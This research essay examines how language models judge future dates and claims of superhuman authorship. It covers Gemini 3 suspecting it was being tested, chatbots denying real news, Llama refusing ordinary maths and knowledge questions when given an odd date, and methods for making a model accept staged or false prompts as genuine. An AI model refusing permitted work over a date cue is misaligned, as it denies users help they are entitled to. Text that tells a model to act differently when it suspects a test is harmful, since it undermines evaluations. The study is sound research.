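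Models fill these gaps with related material from their training data. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending-machine business that told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Another Claude model, given the start of a sentence about its secret goal, completed it with making paperclips, a standard motive for machines in stories about AI takeover. Nostalgebraist also thinks developers should not teach the assistant to describe itself as a next-token predictor. If a character's only trait is to do what it would probably do, the description is circular, like p(x) = p(x), and doesn't determine how the character behaves.

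The commenter evhub agreed with most of the essay *the void* but doubted that the corpus has much influence on the final character. In evhub's toy model, the assistant can be good or bad. More writing about dangerous AI might shift the odds by a couple of bits, but the later training that turns a model into an assistant has an effect many orders of magnitude stronger. Another commenter replied that many different characters would behave well throughout that training, and that the corpus affects which one the model ends up with. This reply seems strongest for situations the training rarely covers, which probably include a paper dated 2100.

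## What language models do with future dates and grand claims

A calibrated predictor should doubt future dates and claims of superhuman authorship, but there is little evidence on whether real models do. Much of that evidence comes from assistants, which developers train to be cautious in ways that have little to do with prediction, and some of the best-known cases are single conversations posted online.

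### Early trials with GPT-3.5

When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they added "ARC Technical Report:" in front, as if the text came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, the model wrote an introduction announcing that the report "presents a full solution" and listing what it would cover, including a set of principles for designing AI systems. None of the principles appears in the sample. The more serious heading led the model to predict a more confident document, which fits the idea that it was guessing at an author, but a competent imitator could have written every sentence. Hubinger and colleagues concede that they could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution.

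They drew only one sample for each heading and set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so the software always took the most probable token. The output therefore doesn't show how much probability the model gave to each possible author. A model that gave a genuine solver a 5% chance would probably have written the same text as one that gave it no chance.

Both trials used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had further trained on human feedback. Hubinger and colleagues also tried some of the prompts on davinci, a base model. At temperature zero it mostly repeated itself or reproduced memorised text, though it too seemed not to predict that a solution would follow the heading.

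The paper once had another example, with a future date in the heading. Hubinger and colleagues removed it after more trials left them unsure the effect was real. In one of these trials, they showed newspaper excerpts to text-davinci-002, another tuned version of GPT-3.5, and asked whether each was authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when nothing else in the article indicated the year.

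That looks like the inference to an imitator, but other results from the same trial do not. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, although the later date should be no easier to believe. It accepted a story about Democrats doing well in the midterm elections in odd-numbered years, when the United States holds no midterms, and a story about snow in New York in July. A model that accepts such stories is not weighing evidence about authorship very carefully, and it may have rejected some future dates only because they were unfamiliar.

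Hubinger and colleagues wrote that they "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction, but they gave no counts. They also noticed that the model tended to use "today" for the real present, even when they told it to write from a later date.

### Where a base model places the present

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) later gave 13 base models the opening "In 1950 there", then "In 1951 there", and so on up to 2050. For each year they compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". These five words together accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average. The first year in which the present and future forms became more likely than the past forms was, on average, less than a year from the model's training cutoff.

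Only somebody writing after 2040 would normally begin a sentence with "In 2040 there were", so by default a base model writes as someone living at about the time its corpus ends. The researchers also measured the probability that six models assigned to whole sentences such as "The mood was celebratory in 2040", and to the same sentences with "is", for every year from 1900 to 2250. The probability of both versions rose as the year approached the cutoff and fell sharply there, so these models assign low probability to any mention of a later year.

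This result may show less than it seems to, because simple counting can produce it too. The training data for OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is public, so the researchers could count which tense followed each year in it. The counts closely matched the models' probabilities. In a second stage of training on a different mix of text, the year at which the models changed tense moved from 2021 or 2022 to 2023 or 2024, and the year implied by the counts also moved later.

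A harder version of the task gave an event without its year. The opening "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there" refers to the 2028 Games, well past these models' training cutoff. A model that recalled the date and worked out that the Games had not yet happened should switch to the future tense. The OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters preferred the past tense even for future events. Models of this size apparently can match a tense to a stated year but don't work out the year from the event. Inferring from a false attribution that the writer is an imitator would take several more steps of this kind.

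The researchers also tested whether a claim about the date changes what a model writes. They trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to read the current year from its system prompt, the text that a developer places ahead of the user's message. They then gave it each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. When asked what year it was, the model gave the stated year 94.6% of the time, but its choice of tense matched that year only 1.7% of the time. For example, when told that the year was 2223, it said so when asked but still switched to the future tense at 2023.

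Larger assistants generally did better, but unevenly. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the 27-billion-parameter version adjusted its tenses correctly for 53.3% of the stated years and the 9-billion-parameter version for 1.1%, although both could always repeat the year.

When a model continues a text dated 2223 but treats 2100 as the future, this is probably because the link between years and tenses is so common in the corpus that one sentence in a prompt cannot override it. The error resembles a careless forgery, but it is weak evidence that the model is predicting a forger. A person pretending to write in 2223 would have no trouble with tenses, and neither would an ideal predictor of that person.

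Some other studies suggest that models keep track of what they have learned and when. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model in six successive stages. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could distinguish items learned in the first stage from those learned in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for items the classifier had not seen. However, this signal reflects the order of learning, so it does not exist for an event absent from the model's training data.

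For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI assistant, what it knew about 20 events. It reported reliable knowledge of 12 and none of the other eight, including the 2024 Paris Olympics. But self-reports are a poor guide to a model's training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that assistants may state a cutoff that is too early while inventing events from long after the real one.

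### Assistants that reject the true date

A base model has no settled estimate of the current year. When van Adrichem and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 base models for the year in ten ways, the answers varied, averaged between 2011 and 2016, and had a probability of around 5%. After the first round of assistant training, all ten prompts gave 2023 with a probability above 50%. When the researchers shifted every year in that training data by a fixed amount, the answer shifted by nearly the same amount. An assistant's confidence about the date therefore comes largely from its assistant training.

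This confidence has caused some odd exchanges. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model had seen data only through 2024 and at first had no internet connection. The model accused Karpathy of tricking it about the date, then accepted the date once it could look up current information. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that other users replied with similar stories of trying to convince a model who a country's leader was.

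*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes asking Gemini 3 to edit a nonfiction newsletter about AI. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but Gemini's reasoning treated that date as in the future and the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". This was partly because the newsletter mentioned GPT-5, which Gemini did not think existed. Gemini could also recite a string that a benchmark's makers plant in their files so that anyone can detect models trained on them. The writer concluded that Google had probably trained Gemini on a broad set of benchmark data. If so, the model may have had good reason to associate strange inputs with tests.

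*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from February 2026, gives further excerpts from Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning about real search results:

- Asked who led the US Department of War, it decided that news items from 2026 suggested "alternate reality or satire".
- Asked about a podcast that the vice president had hosted, it called the results almost certainly simulated and concluded that somebody was testing it.
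- Asked for the most surprising events of the year so far, it considered a faulty clock, a request for predictions and the possibility that it was "a future model with future data".

These are close to the explanations a calibrated predictor should consider for a page with an impossible date, but they were wrong in Gemini's case. Gemini may have erred because genuine documents from after the cutoff are almost absent from the corpus but common in use. Every conversation with a released assistant takes place after the cutoff, and its searches often return genuine later documents. A model that is well calibrated about its corpus can therefore be badly wrong about the situation in which people use it.

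Gemini's answers in these cases were nearly always reasonable, despite the reasoning behind them. The excerpts only summarize that reasoning. The writers chose them because they were strange, and nobody counted how often Gemini reasoned this way. A commenter on the second post wondered whether the suspicion was a side effect of training Gemini to resist prompt injection, which is text on a web page meant to take control of an assistant. Another thought Google could easily train the suspicion out of the model.

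Language models can reject recent news as false, just as they do dates. In January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning *Wired* asked the free versions of several chatbots the same question about it. According to the *Wired* account quoted in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." The AI search service Perplexity also denied it and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly. In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus blamed a basic flaw in language models, which he considers stuck at the time of their training. He also wrote that OpenAI had apparently fixed this error within a few hours.

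A model without access to the news had reason to doubt the capture, since most claims that one country has suddenly seized another's president are false. But it should not have flatly denied it, because a model whose corpus ended months ago has no evidence about what happened overnight. A calibrated answer would have been that the capture was unlikely but that the model could not know. The denial was even harder to justify for Perplexity, because its main function is searching for current reports.

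Refusals triggered by a date look more like trained caution. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) studied six small and medium-sized assistants whose software adds a date to the system prompt. Switching between dates from 2024 to 2026 hardly changed their test scores. The researchers then searched about 3.7 million dates, from year 0 to 9999, for those that would change the outputs most. With a date in 3846, the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell by 36.5 percentage points. With a date in 1342, its score on school mathematics problems fell by 28.1 points.

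Most of the losses came from refusals. Llama's software also puts the model's knowledge cutoff in the system prompt, and the dates that caused losses were all far from that cutoff. The other four assistants, from other developers, showed no statistically significant loss. One of them, SmolLM3, did no worse on the knowledge test when given a date in 8136.

These are the worst cases a deliberate search could find, so they are weak evidence about typical use, but they do help show where the behaviour comes from. An arithmetic problem has the same answer in 1342 as in 2026. A base model that took the date for part of a story might continue the story, with or without solving the problem. Some developers' assistants, by contrast, decline to answer because the date looks wrong. If a base model treats an attribution as doubtful, this shows only in the text it writes next. An assistant may comment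 on the doubt, refuse the request or, as Gemini did, mention the doubt only in its reasoning and answer anyway.

### Telling invented news from real news

Even a model that judges a document only by its content may mistake improbable claims for invented ones. *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos* (2026) describes a language model that judged videos this way. It correctly rejected a post claiming that an asteroid had struck the moon, noting that such an event would have been reported everywhere. It also rejected a genuine video about a construction worker impaled on a steel bar, calling the accident "highly improbable". Both verdicts rest on a low prior, but the second was wrong because rare accidents do happen and people film them.

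*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) measures this on a larger scale, in systems that read recent news and then forecast events. For each of 195 forecasting questions, the researchers put one invented article among the five passages that a system received. They then showed four models each passage separately, with the date, and asked whether it was fabricated. The models could not reliably tell the invented articles from the genuine ones. A forecaster that discarded every passage its model flagged would have lost a third or more of its real news.

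The models did much better when they were given all five passages together and told that exactly one was false. They picked the false one in 94% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. Comparing the passages may have helped, for instance where the invented article contradicted the others. Being told the number of fakes may also have helped, because the model only had to rank the passages, not estimate how common fabrication is. In terms of Bayes' rule, it may have had useful likelihood ratios but a poor prior. A poor prior would be a problem for any model deciding whether a textbook from 2067 is genuine, since no one tells it how many such textbooks are genuine.

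A model can identify a text as suspicious and still rely on it. When a forecasting system had the invented article in its context, it cited the invented event as the basis for its forecast. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content circulating online and found that several gave misinformation, in some cases even after the charity had published a correction. These chatbots were too trusting, while Gemini was too suspicious, and the same model can make either mistake depending on the subject.

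Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put a false statement in a tag marked "facts" in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, an assistant, and asked simple questions that depended on it. The unmodified model answered as if the statement were its own knowledge only 9% of the time. The other 91% includes answers that went along with the statement but named the prompt as its source. When the model went along with a false statement, it nearly always named the prompt.

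The researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words. They gave the unmodified model answers asserting the false fact, which came from a version they had retrained to accept such facts. Words such as "false" and "wrong" came up far more often when the unmodified model processed these answers than when its prompt contained no fact. Evidently, the model could treat text labeled "facts" as somebody's claim without accepting it. However, the researchers found that small models often already act as if they believe the staged scenarios in ordinary system prompts, though acting on a scenario takes no superhuman knowledge.

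### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have given base models openings attributed to future or superhuman authors and measured how the models continued them. The closest studies give an assistant an expert persona, which changes its accuracy unpredictably, according to research cited by Zahran and colleagues.

The main obstacle to a direct test is that nobody can supply a genuine superhuman text to compare with the model's attempt. Researchers could avoid this by training a small model on a corpus they made themselves, as Andreas did with his imaginary encyclopedia. Suppose the corpus contains lists of multiplications, some by calculators, which get 99% of the answers right, and others by people, who get 60% right. Most lists have no heading, so the model has plenty of opportunity to learn to multiply as the calculators do. A few have the heading "By a perfect calculator",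 but people wrote nine out of ten of these as a joke.

A calibrated predictor should give the right answer to the first problem under this heading 63.9% of the time (a tenth of 99% plus nine-tenths of 60%). A model that takes the heading at face value would be right 99% of the time. The researchers could then reduce the share of genuine headings to one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and make the heading rarer. That would test the argument's weakest premise, that training calibrates a model even on headings it hardly ever sees. They could also invent a heading that never appears in the corpus, such as "By a flawless machine", to see whether the model carries over what it has learned about false headings in general.

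A second experiment would compare genuine documents from 2025 with pieces that people wrote before 2023 while pretending to write in 2025. OLMo 2 would suit this test because its corpus ended in 2023. Researchers would measure how much probability the base model gives each text with and without a heading that gives the date as 2025. The measurement without a heading is needed because genuine text from 2025 contains unfamiliar names, which make it less probable whatever the model infers about the author. If the model treats a future date as a sign of imitation, the heading should raise the probability of the pretended texts more than that of the genuine ones. The result should reverse if researchers repeat the test with genuine and pretended texts dated before the cutoff.

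In both experiments the researchers should sample at random, since a temperature of zero would show only the most likely author. If the genuine author has a probability of one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They should also run the same prompts on an assistant built from the same base model, so that they can attribute any difference to the later training.

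If a small model showed no sign of doubting a false heading, the result would be hard to interpret. The OLMo 2 models could not work out that the 2028 Olympics were still to come, so they might accept a false heading only because they are too weak to doubt it. Running the experiment on base models of increasing size would be more informative. If the argument is right, the larger models should accept the heading less readily.

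## Adding supporting evidence to the prompt

If a bare heading leaves a predictor nearly certain that an imitator wrote the text, a user can add evidence to make the heading more believable. Hubinger and colleagues propose this as a way to get a model to treat a textbook as real research instead of fiction. The prompt would show that the textbook was online on several different days and did not first appear on 1 April. It would also include detailed technical analyses by other people, articles from reliable news sources, and cryptographically signed statements in which alignment researchers agree that the textbook contains a valid solution. Hubinger and colleagues call this "getting more cameras" and think it should keep confusion with fiction from being a severe problem in the long run.

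### How much a good review helps

In the invented corpus described earlier, the odds were 1 to 999 that a text credited to a superhuman author in its heading really had one. Suppose 400 of the 999 imitators are joking, and half of the jokers publish on 1 April. A textbook published on any other day cannot be one of those 200 jokes, so the odds improve to about 1 to 800. Seeing the textbook on several days rules out a prank deleted the next morning, but this adds even less because forums usually keep their old jokes.

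A technical review is stronger evidence. If half of genuine textbooks come with one and a tenth of imitations do, the review has a likelihood ratio of 5. It raises the odds that the textbook is genuine from 1 to 999 to 5 to 999, a probability of about 0.5%. If every further review also multiplied the odds by 5, five reviews would raise the probability to 76% and seven to 99%, so a few pages of praise would be enough for the predictor to treat the textbook as genuine.

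However, an imitator who has invented one review can easily invent another. Suppose 80% of imitators who include one review also include a second, compared with 90% of genuine authors. The second review then multiplies the odds that the author is genuine by only 1.125. Even if each later review raised the odds by the same factor, the probability that the author is genuine would be only 1.4% after ten reviews.

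Agreement between independent witnesses can be very strong evidence. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on proof in court, gives the example of two eyewitnesses who tell the same unusual story. Two liars who had never met would be unlikely to invent the same story, so the testimonies together can be worth more than the sum of their separate contributions. But one person writing both testimonies can easily make them agree. The predictor therefore has to use the probability of the whole prompt under each explanation, because multiplying a separate likelihood ratio for every document would count the same evidence many times.

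Supporting evidence also changes which kind of imitator is most likely. Suppose the 999 imitators are 700 novelists and jokers, 250 sincere amateurs and 49 forgers. The table shows what happens when the user adds a full set of reviews, news stories and endorsements. All the figures are invented.

| Explanation | Probability before | Share who would supply such evidence | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
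| Genuine superhuman author | 0.1% | 50% | 1.1% |
| Forger | 4.9% | 50% | 55% |
| Sincere amateur | 25% | 5% | 28% |
| Novelist or joker | 70% | 1% | 16% |

The genuine author and the forger are both now 11 times as likely as before. The output would probably look much better to the user, because forgers write more convincing textbooks than novelists do. This may be why GPT-3.5 became more confident without offering a solution when Hubinger and colleagues added "ARC Technical Report:" to their heading.

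More evidence of this kind can't rule out the forgers. Even if it eliminated every novelist, joker and amateur, 49 forgers would remain for each genuine author, leaving a 2% chance that the author is genuine. In general, text that a careful forger could write as easily as an honest publisher cannot raise the odds of a genuine author above the ratio of genuine authors to careful forgers.

### When everybody agrees

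Too much agreement can even make a claim less likely. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates this effect for police line-ups. It assumes that a witness at a fair line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It also assumes that a line-up is occasionally biased, perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else, and that each witness then picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not.

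If a suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, and 1% of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses. It then falls as more witnesses agree, because a long run of identifications is more typical of a biased line-up than of a fair one with a guilty suspect. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of ancient Jewish law that required a court to acquit a defendant it had unanimously found guilty of a capital crime.

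In a prompt, the equivalent of a biased line-up is a single person writing all the documents. Gunn and colleagues assumed that a biased line-up is equally likely with a guilty or an innocent suspect, so the probability of guilt falls back to 50% and no lower. But a person who wrote all the reviews in a prompt would almost always be an imitator, so ten glowing reviews could make a genuine author less likely than no reviews would. Real textbooks also get complaints, lists of errors and arguments about who had the idea first. Adding a hostile review might not help much, because a good novelist could include one too.

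### Real observations and typed ones

Hubinger and colleagues' proposal would work much better if each observation reached the predictor separately. Writing a news article about a textbook is fairly easy, but getting it onto a newspaper's website is much harder, and getting it onto several newspapers' websites on the same day is harder still. For most of their paper, they assume that a user can condition on almost any observation, including that an article is really on a particular site, but they acknowledge that this is difficult with current models.

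An ordinary language model receives the newspaper articles, reviews and dates in the same user-typed text as the claim they support, so the user could have made them up too. Labels that developers attach to documents during training might come closer to independent evidence.

Even real observations would not rule out an honest mistake. In the discussion of *Conditioning Generative Models*, a commenter asked whether a user could separate worlds where something is true from worlds where everyone wrongly believes it. Jermyn replied that his observations need not be text and could include physical newspapers reporting that a laboratory had solved alignment. The commenter pointed out that the laboratory might have announced a solution in good faith and been wrong, and Jermyn agreed. More newspapers would not help, because they would all repeat the same announcement.

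It is also unclear how much such details affect the predictions of real models. Hubinger and colleagues list this as an open problem because many of their solutions depend on it, and GPT-3.5 accepted a story about snow in New York in July. If a contradiction like that doesn't affect a model's predictions, the details a user adds to avoid one might not either. A model sensitive to every detail would respond to the supporting evidence, but its predictions would also reflect the possibility that a forger wrote it.

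### Evidence that is easy to check and hard to produce

A prompt can include evidence that an ordinary forger could not produce. The prime factors of RSA-2048, the 617-digit number mentioned earlier, are each about 309 digits long, and a forger who guessed would have less than one chance in 10³⁰⁰ of being right. Including the correct factors would rule out ordinary imitators, even if only one genuine author in a billion would think of doing so. The remaining candidates would be people with a new factoring method, a very powerful quantum computer or a leak from whoever created the number.

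The signed endorsements also belong in this category. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Without the secret key, a user can only write that the signatures are valid, which is no stronger evidence than any other sentence in the prompt. A user could persuade real researchers to sign a false statement, but their signatures would show only that they had signed it. A good predictor would assign some probability to the researchers having signed it to help with an experiment.

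The predictor must also be able to check the evidence. Current models probably can't multiply two 309-digit numbers while predicting a single token, and to a model that can't, the right factors would be no better evidence than two invented numbers of the same length. A predictor also can't know who will be prime minister in 2090, as a reader in 2100 could, so a user can make up a name. By contrast, checking factors or a complete proof requires no knowledge of the future.

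The user does not have the factors, and their absence is also evidence. Its weight depends on how often a genuine author would have included such a proof. An ordinary textbook has little reason to print the factors of a large number, so if one genuine textbook in 100 did, their absence would lower the odds by only 1%. But someone writing from 2100 to convince sceptics in the 2020s would almost certainly include a proof of this kind. If 99 out of 100 such authors did, its absence would cut the odds from 1:999 to about 1:100,000. Adding endorsements makes a prompt look more like a document written to convince sceptics, which makes the missing proof more suspicious.

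### Filtering the prompt and leaving things out

Hubinger and colleagues discuss two ways to stop the predictor from recognising its input as a prompt. The first uses a discriminator, a separate model that classifies texts as real documents or prompts. A user could generate many versions of a prompt and keep only those that the discriminator classifies as real.

This works only if the discriminator is as good at spotting prompts as the predictor is. Suppose it is slightly worse and wrongly accepts one prompt in 1,000. A user who tries 10,000 versions would get about ten accepted, all with flaws that the discriminator misses but the predictor may notice.

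Even a perfect discriminator would not rule out imitators. It only distinguishes prompts from documents that people really published, so a published hoax, such as an April Fools' textbook on a forum, would pass. The filter might therefore only move probability from "this is a prompt" to "this is a hoax". A discriminator that checked whether the attribution was true would be more useful, but nobody has genuine texts from 2067 to train it on.

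The second way is to leave out anything that nobody can fake today, such as a full camera frame from the future, and let the predictor fill it in. The gap itself may reveal that the prompt is fake, and Hubinger and colleagues think it would be difficult to be confident of having left out every such detail.

A gap can also cause trouble later. Suppose a user makes the predictor nearly sure that the author is genuine and writing from 2100, and the text reaches a point where that author would give the factors of RSA-2048. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power would work them out, but a real one would have to write 309 plausible digits that are almost certainly wrong. Those digits then become part of the text it continues, where they are strong evidence of an imitator. The same would happen at the decisive step of a proof that the predictor could not find.

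Hubinger and colleagues conclude that attempts to hide the prompt are unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a model that recognises a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the same text really appeared, though they are quite uncertain whether training would produce one. Such a model would no longer respond to a prompt by writing more of the prompt, but it would still continue a page dated 2067 as someone imitating a page from that year would.

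### Showing a genuine result

A user who has something no imitator could have written can put it in the prompt. G. H. Hardy had to judge evidence of this kind in 1913, when he received Ramanujan's letter. Stephen Wolfram describes more typical messages in *Who Was Ramanujan?*. For many years he has received a steady trickle of them, making bold claims about prime numbers, relativity or consciousness with little or no support.

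Ramanujan's letters to Hardy contained the bare statements of about 120 theorems. In a lecture printed in *Ramanujan* (reissued in 1999), Hardy explained how he judged them. He recognised a few formulas and proved two of the integrals, with much more trouble than he had expected. Three others were completely beyond him, and he decided that only a mathematician of the highest class could have written them. He considered whether the writer might be dishonest but rejected the idea because "great mathematicians are commoner than thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill". The formulas had ruled out an ordinary crank, so Hardy only had to compare how common the remaining explanations were.

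Hardy counted even Ramanujan's mistakes in his favour. One formula he quoted from the letters was false, but unlike an amateur's mistake, it was a real approximation to the quantity in question. It led to his later work with Ramanujan on partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum.

Suppose a user has an unpublished, correct proof of Goldbach's conjecture and puts it under the heading from 2100. A predictor that can follow the proof should rule out nearly all the novelists, jokers and amateurs, and infer that the writer either found the proof or got it from someone who did. Theft is more plausible here than it was when Hardy read Ramanujan's letter in 1913, because copying one proof takes no skill, whereas Ramanujan had sent dozens of unfamiliar results. Several unrelated new results would make copying less likely. A predictor that cannot follow the proof can judge it only by its appearance,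 and most texts that look like proofs of Goldbach's conjecture come from amateurs.

A proof in the prompt would support the claimed ability much more than the claimed date, since it would be just as correct in 2026 as in 2100. If a model's corpus ended two years ago, a theorem that mathematicians proved last year is some evidence that the text was written after the cutoff. But it only suggests a date around when they could first have proved the theorem, which is long before a claimed date such as 2067.

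Evidence of ability has a similar limit. Jermyn suggested opening the prompt with 132 theorems that Alice had proved, to make the overconfident researcher he called Confused Alice less likely. He acknowledged that if users can only show problems that humans have solved, they can't make Alice much more capable than the best humans. Known proofs are even weaker evidence than that, since anybody with a good library could copy them. The less remarkable authors who could have written the same text are usually more common, so a calibrated predictor should give them most of the weight. A user who wants an author decades ahead of today's researchers would need to include results that are equally far ahead.

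Jermyn tried to get around this by adding endorsements of results that the user doesn't have. In his second version, Alice has solved 47 open problems in mathematics and alignment, and three automatic proof checkers and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. In a typed prompt, this is a claim with ten invented endorsements. But Jermyn also added a useful step, starting the interview by asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them.

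A user could combine this with repeated sampling to get a genuine result to start from. The user would run each sample's proof through an automatic checker until one passed, then let that sample continue to the subject of alignment, with the proof still in its context as evidence. The method works only if the predictor can find the proof and genuine samples are common enough for one to turn up.

Hubinger and colleagues warn against feeding a model's results back into its prompt. A year's worth of research appearing overnight is even less likely than the same research appearing over a year, so each round makes the results harder to explain as human work. They expect the model would eventually conclude, correctly, that a predictive model like itself had produced the research.

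## Labelling the corpus with dates and sources

In a typed prompt, the user supplies both the claim about the author and all the evidence for it. A model's developer could add information that authors don't control. Before training, the developer's software would label every document with the web address where it was found and the date it was collected. A short story set in 2067 but collected in 2019 would get a 2019 label. From enough such documents, a model could learn that dates in a text are often false but dates in a label are almost always right.

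To ask for an article from 2035, the user would put a label with that date and the address of a reliable site in front of the prompt. The label is false, but every label in the training data was true, so Hubinger and colleagues think the model is more likely to write its best attempt at a future article, rather than a present-day article that claims to be from the future.

### Getting the model to predict the label

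Hubinger and colleagues would put each label between special markers at a random point in the document, with the date and the address in random order. They credit the idea to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. A model that saw labels only at the top of documents would learn to predict text from labels. If a label can appear anywhere, the model also has to predict the label from the text before it.

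A user could type the Goldbach heading dated 3 May 2100, add the marker that opens a label, and look at the probability the model assigns to each date and address. If most of the probability goes to fiction sites and to dates before the training cutoff, the model is treating the heading as an imitation, and the user can tell this before reading any of the proof. The user could check again after each page to see whether the model's own text had changed these probabilities.

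Smaller models have already learned to predict dates in a similar way. *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models* (2021) describes a model that reads a special date token with each text and learns to fill in the token when it is missing. Duderstadt and Helm applied the method to about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019 in *A Model of the Language Process* (2026). By the end of training, their model filled in the right year 70% of the time.

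The same model shows that a label can be correct and still have little effect on the text. It filled the blank in "President ___ made a speech today" with Obama for every year. The model did associate each president with the right years, but Obama's starting probability was too high for any year to outweigh. When Duderstadt and Helm gave the four likeliest names equal starting probabilities, the answers matched each president's time in office. They suspect the cause was an uneven corpus or the base model they started with, which was trained without dates. If the base model was the cause, a developer would do better to include labels from the beginning of training.

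### What labels do in larger models

Some labels make training cheaper, which gives developers a commercial reason to try them. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the source site's address in front of each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well across ten tests as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

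The addresses also affected the finished model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site in front of the question and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues also invented a suitable address for each test, such as factquizmaster.com, which raised the average score from 56.7% to 57.2%. The same addresses made almost no difference to a model trained without labels.

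So a label can affect a model that has never seen it, as a 2035 label would need to. But factquizmaster.com presumably worked because it resembles the addresses of real trivia sites. A model might treat a 2035 label like a 2025 one and write an article from 2025. Gao and colleagues also found that scrambled codes could replace the addresses, and concluded that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A code for one group of documents gives a model no information about a group it has never seen. A date can give that information only if the model learns that years come in order. Duderstadt and Helm found some evidence that models can learn this, since their model represented its 30 years as points along a curve in chronological order.

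Labels also have drawbacks. Gao and colleagues did not train their model to predict the addresses, because preliminary trials suggested that doing so slightly hurt its performance. Their model would therefore be no use for generating a guess about a text's source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that full web addresses reduced the training data needed by even more, with 60 billion tokens matching the performance of 100 billion unlabelled ones, but that labels for topic or quality gave no reduction. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using artificial languages, that labels can make a model worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short extract. A model uses that skill to guess who wrote a prompt, so labelled training might leave it worse at recognising an imitator when the prompt has no label.

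### How often a future label would be genuine

Labelling software makes mistakes, and a well-calibrated predictor allows for them. Suppose it estimates that 1 document in 10,000 carries a 2035 label by mistake, and that 1 in a million carries one because the collection really ran until 2035. Mistaken 2035 labels then outnumber genuine ones 100 to 1, so a document with that label has about a 1% chance of being labelled correctly.

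This is ten times the share of genuine superhuman authors under the heading in the earlier invented corpus, so less further evidence is needed. Slightly less than 7 bits would make the label as likely genuine as not, and about 13 would make it 99% likely to be genuine. Hubinger and colleagues hope that other details in the prompt can supply this evidence. The wrong samples would also be less deceptive than forgeries, because a mislabelled document is usually an ordinary page that wasn't written to fool anyone. The user could often recognise it from its references. However, if the prompt also includes a heading that promises a solution to alignment, the wrong samples would again include jokes and amateur work, because these can be mislabelled too.

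Recent attempts to build corpora that end at a fixed date suggest that labelling errors are common. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 54 billion tokens of English dated 1700 to 1913, mostly from library books. The model had nevertheless learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library records sometimes date a journal by the year it began, so volumes from many decades later had passed the date filter.

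Classical Chinese books often have no date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) wanted a corpus that ended in 1840 and first dated each book by the earliest dynasty name in its opening lines. This assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus contained very little from after 1644, apart from scattered material as late as the twentieth century. Liu then had a modern language model sort the books again and added rules to catch its mistakes. A final audit still found at least four post-1840 books among 12,262, as well as later prefaces and editors' notes in others.

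These errors put an early date on a late text. For a 2035 label, developers need to guard against the opposite error, a late date on an early text. They can catch one form of it with certainty, because no document in a corpus collected in 2026 can date from 2035. Deleting every label later than the day of collection would leave no false 2035 labels in the training data. The data would still contain errors among past dates, such as a 1964 law in a volume labelled 1905, and a good predictor might assign a similar error rate to labels for future dates.

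Reposting is a harder problem because it produces late labels without any error. If the label gives the date of collection, a web page written in 2026 and still online in 2035 will correctly carry a 2035 label. If 90% of the pages a crawler collects in 2035 were written before then, even a predictor that treats the label as fully accurate will usually write an older page. A developer could label documents by date of composition instead, but would have to infer that date from the text or from the site's own claims, which authors can forge.

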